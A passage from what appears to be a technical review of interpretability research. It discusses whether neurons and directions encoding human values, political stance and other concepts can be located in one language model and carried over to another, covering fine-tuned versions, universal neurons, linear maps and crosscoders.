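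Early experiments on recurrent models dealt with facts and general steering. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used causal tracing and found strong effects at the subject's last token in the middle layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers, much as in transformers. Rank-one editing, which changes a weight matrix so that one input pattern produces a new output, could also insert facts at specific locations. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applied CAA, the steering method based on a difference of means, and probing methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. These experiments make it plausible that value directions can be estimated and used in recurrent models, but they didn't involve human values or select individual channels.

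A hybrid model that keeps ordinary feed-forward layers would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could run ValueLocate or NeVA unchanged on those layers, adding the routing corrections if the layers contain experts. They could then edit the recurrent channels separately to see whether this has any further effect on the value.

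## Carrying a located value from one model to another

The value studies reran their methods on every new model. Reusing a result instead means taking something found in one model, such as a list of neurons, their recorded activations or a value direction, and applying it to another model without locating the value again. Whether this can work depends mostly on whether the two models share an origin.

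### Why neuron numbers are arbitrary

Reordering a layer's neurons leaves its output unchanged because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The table shows the two-neuron layer from the first section with its neurons swapped, again for $x$ = (1, 2). Each neuron's input weights and output weight vector move together.

| | Original layer | Reordered layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Activation 2, output weights (0.5, 0) | Activation 1, output weights (−1, 2) |
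| Neuron 2 | Activation 1, output weights (−1, 2) | Activation 2, output weights (0.5, 0) |
| Layer output | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Output after doubling neuron 1 | (1, 2) | (−1, 4) |

Doubling neuron 1 raises the first coordinate, which tracks security, in the original layer but lowers it in the reordered one. In a gated layer, reordering the neurons also requires moving their gate weights, and the result is the same.

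The number of possible orders for a layer of 14,336 neurons has more than 53,000 digits, and the order a model ends up with is random because training starts from random weights. Suppose a researcher takes the 430 neurons that NeVA selects in one layer and edits the neurons at the same positions in an unrelated model of the same size. Only about 13 of the edited neurons would, by chance, be among the 430 that NeVA would select in that model.

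### From a base model to its chat version

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model's weights, so every neuron keeps its number. It may not keep its function.

Some evidence suggests that most neurons keep their role after instruction tuning. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) linked each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B to the token that its up-projection weights favour most. For 75.4% of neurons, the token was the same in the instruction-tuned version. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so chance agreement would be close to zero. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 is one of the preserved neurons, and its token is "dog". When the researchers fixed its activation at 145 in the tuned model and asked the model for its favourite animal, it always chose dogs.

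*H-Neurons* (2025) examined neurons linked to hallucination, meaning confident false statements. Classifiers trained on these neurons in chat models could still detect hallucination in the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning had changed the neurons' weights very little. However, activations often differed in size between the two versions, so a fixed classification threshold was unreliable. An edit that adds a fixed amount to each activation could have the same problem.

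Neurons are less stable when fine-tuning targets the thing they respond to. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) located neurons that respond to particular kinds of instruction and found that the set changed markedly with fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B, new ones appeared mainly in the early and late layers. How similar two models look also depends on the test text. According to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations on web text, but their late layers differ on instructions. A comparison based on web text could therefore miss changes that affect a chat model's advice.

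No published study seems to have tested whether neurons located for human values in one model carry over to another. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons tracking expected reward, which it calls "value neurons", keep their positions more often than by chance in models fine-tuned from the same base.

A simple test for human values would be to locate a value's neurons in a base model and in its chat version, then divide the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. Two random sets, each containing 3% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 1.5% on this measure. Researchers could then edit the chat model using the base model's list. With NeVA, the overlap would depend mainly on whether tuning had rotated the value direction, because the output weights probably change little. ValueLocate would be more sensitive to changes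 in activations.

### Political neurons carried into the original model

The closest experiment to such a test concerns political stance. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) transferred activations from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to the original models before fine-tuning. This is a different group from the one that developed RARE.

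Their training data consist of about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For every topic, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and scored each neuron by how far its activations differed:

$$s_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{k,t}^{\text{right}} - a_{k,t}^{\text{left}}\right)^2}$$

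Here $T$ is the number of response tokens. Comparing the two copies by subtracting one activation of neuron $k$ from the other makes sense only because the neurons have the same numbering in both copies.

For each topic, the researchers kept the top 5% of neurons. They called a neuron "general" if it made the top 5% for all six topics, and called the rest of each topic's set "topic-specific", though a topic-specific neuron can still belong to several topics. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and each topic's specific ones about 0.65%, so about 87% of each topic's set was general.

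Six unrelated selections would share almost no neurons, so this overlap isn't due to chance, but it may have a cause other than politics. The score measures absolute differences, so it favours neurons whose activations are large on any text. A difference in tone between left-leaning and right-leaning answers would also raise it. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, well above the middle layers where ValueLocate found its value neurons. Comparing two copies trained on the same answers in a different order would show which neurons score high regardless of stance.

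Zhang and colleagues tested the neurons with activation patching. They gave a prompt to the right-leaning copy, recorded the activations of the selected neurons, and inserted those activations into the same neurons of the original model while it wrote its answer. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left (−1) or right (+1), and the stance score was the average of these labels. The original models leaned left on almost every topic. Llama-3.1-8B's scores ranged from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy.

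Patching the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the political right across the topics. Patching topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the topic they came from, with small shifts elsewhere. The other three models behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts and describe no control in which random neurons were patched. The judge had no neutral label, so a balanced answer had to count as left or right.

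The researchers give exact numbers for a second experiment, which measured side effects. Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about one topic also shifts its stance on the other five. They repeated the fine-tuning with the output weights of the general neurons frozen. The table shows the root-mean-square shift on the other five topics, averaged over the six training topics, on a stance scale from −1 to +1.

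| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the unintended shift by 33% to 40%, while freezing random neurons didn't help. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as about 20%, which matches the absolute drop of 0.20 in three of the models. For Llama-3.2-3B, they report 20.3%, but their table gives a drop of 0.15. The answers' grammar and relevance scores changed little.

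When Llama-3.1-8B learned right-leaning answers about crime, the shift on other topics was 0.43 with the 5% threshold but 0.70 with the 25% threshold. This is hard to explain, because the larger set contains every neuron in the smaller one, so freezing it should protect the other topics at least as well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger shift to the 25% threshold separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Training may also have changed the stance through the weights that were not frozen.

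These results make it plausible that researchers could carry value neurons between versions of one model, and that freezing shared ones could limit value leakage during fine-tuning. But patching is an inconvenient way to edit a model, because the fine-tuned copy has to process the same prompt to supply the activations. Results from four models also don't show that neurons transfer between families, because Zhang and colleagues located a separate set in each model.

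### Neurons that recur in separate training runs

Unrelated models can still develop neurons that do the same job but have different index numbers, and finding them requires comparing activations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They ran each model on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. They then repeated the calculation with the neurons in each layer randomly mixed, to get a baseline. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation with any neuron in each other model, averaged across those models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

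In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. Most of the universal neurons had clear functions, such as responding to a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. This share depends heavily on the threshold, with a cut-off of 0.4 giving 11.3% and 0.6 giving 2.4%. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, but those in the middle layers, which the value studies usually examine, were the least likely to stay universal.

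These conditions were favourable because the models shared a design and training data. If 1% to 5% of NeVA's 6,900 neurons in Llama-3-8B had counterparts in a second training run, about 70 to 350 neurons would match. The share could be lower between model families, or higher if value neurons are unusually consistent. Both counts come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

To find a neuron's counterpart in a larger model from a different family, researchers first have to line up the two models' activations, because different families split text into different tokens. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this when it correlates neurons between models. In gated models, researchers should also look for strong negative correlations, because the counterpart's activations may have the opposite sign.

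### Mapping a direction between models

A value direction doesn't depend on how a model numbers its neurons, but it does depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which also differ between models. Researchers can estimate how the two sets of coordinates correspond by running both models on the same texts and fitting a linear map with a constant:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

A steering direction is a difference between two vectors, so the constant $b$ cancels and the direction in model B is $M d_A$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which carried steering vectors from smaller to larger models, gives a formula that still adds $b$. If $b$ is large, this pushes the transferred directions for all concepts the same way.

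A probe needs a different rule because it reads the stream instead of changing it. If $h_A \approx M' h_B + b'$ is the map fitted in reverse, the probe's score $w \cdot h_A$ is approximately $(M'^{\top} w) \cdot h_B$ plus a constant, so the probe's weights in model B are $M'^{\top} w$. The steering rule would give the wrong direction unless the map were a pure rotation.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two kinds of transfer between chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts based on Wikipedia sentences, then carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the other two. They compared steering effects at a strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount.

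| Carried direction | Share of the receiving model's own result |
|---|---|
| Probe (accuracy above chance) | 81% to 91% |
| Difference of means (steering effect) | 44% to 93% |

The probe kept more of its performance than steering did in 11 of the 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the two concepts. A map fitted on everyday dilemmas might therefore carry value directions better.

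The study is also relevant to NeVA's use of probes. Within a single model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two methods had about the same effect.

Other experiments use different maps. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map to the vectors that two models use to score the next token. After mapping, steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation on some words and tested it on others, using a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs as a control. Sadeghi and Becker also cite 2025 work that used nonlinear autoencoders to carry steering vectors between models. Under a nonlinear map $f$,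 a direction $d$ has no single counterpart, because $f(h + d) - f(h)$ depends on the starting point $h$.

None of these experiments appears to have used directions for Schwartz's values.

### Dictionaries of features for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary of features on several models together instead of fitting a map. This dictionary, called a crosscoder, has a separate vector for each feature in each model, so a feature found in one model comes with its counterparts in the others.

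In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5% of the features for things found in only one of the models. They carried steering directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic (excessively flattering) behaviour from Llama to Qwen. For each direction, they picked the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. With the sycophantic direction, Qwen's replies closely resembled those of the steered Llama model, though the evidence is examples rather than scores.

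Of the features in these experiments, the ones that did not transfer are the most like human values. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it switched censorship on or off. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and steering with it produced claims of American superiority. Neither a map nor a dictionary can carry an attitude into a model that has no counterpart for it. Security and benevolence are more likely to have counterparts in every model, but models could still differ in what they treat as secure or benevolent.

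A joint dictionary can also make models look more alike than they are. When *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied the method to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained separately, the standard training objective appeared to overestimate how much the two models shared. Reserving features for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, reduces this bias but sometimes labels a shared feature as exclusive to one model.

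*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built one dictionary for four base models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Its features' activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features matched afterwards between separate dictionaries. Researchers can add a new model by training only its connections to the dictionary, and keep the existing feature descriptions. In principle, they could identify a feature for a value once and look it up in each new model, but Ognev and colleagues tested the dictionary on general text, not on values.

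### From a carried direction back to neurons

NeVA's ranking could use a carried direction to locate neurons in a new model, but small errors in the direction would change which neurons it selects. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the carried direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the new model's own value direction. A neuron with a similarity of 0.05 to the true direction would then score about 0.035 on average, give or take 0.011. If output weights are mostly random, NeVA's 3% cut-off is about 0.034, so nearly half of such neurons would fall below it.

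Carrying the direction over to a new model wouldn't save much work either. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 texts through both models to fit their maps, while ConVA's pairs for all ten values total 2,000 short texts, and only the new model has to process them. For values that already have good text pairs, estimating the direction again takes less computation and is probably more accurate. A map is more useful for values without such pairs, or for testing whether two models represent a value in the same way.
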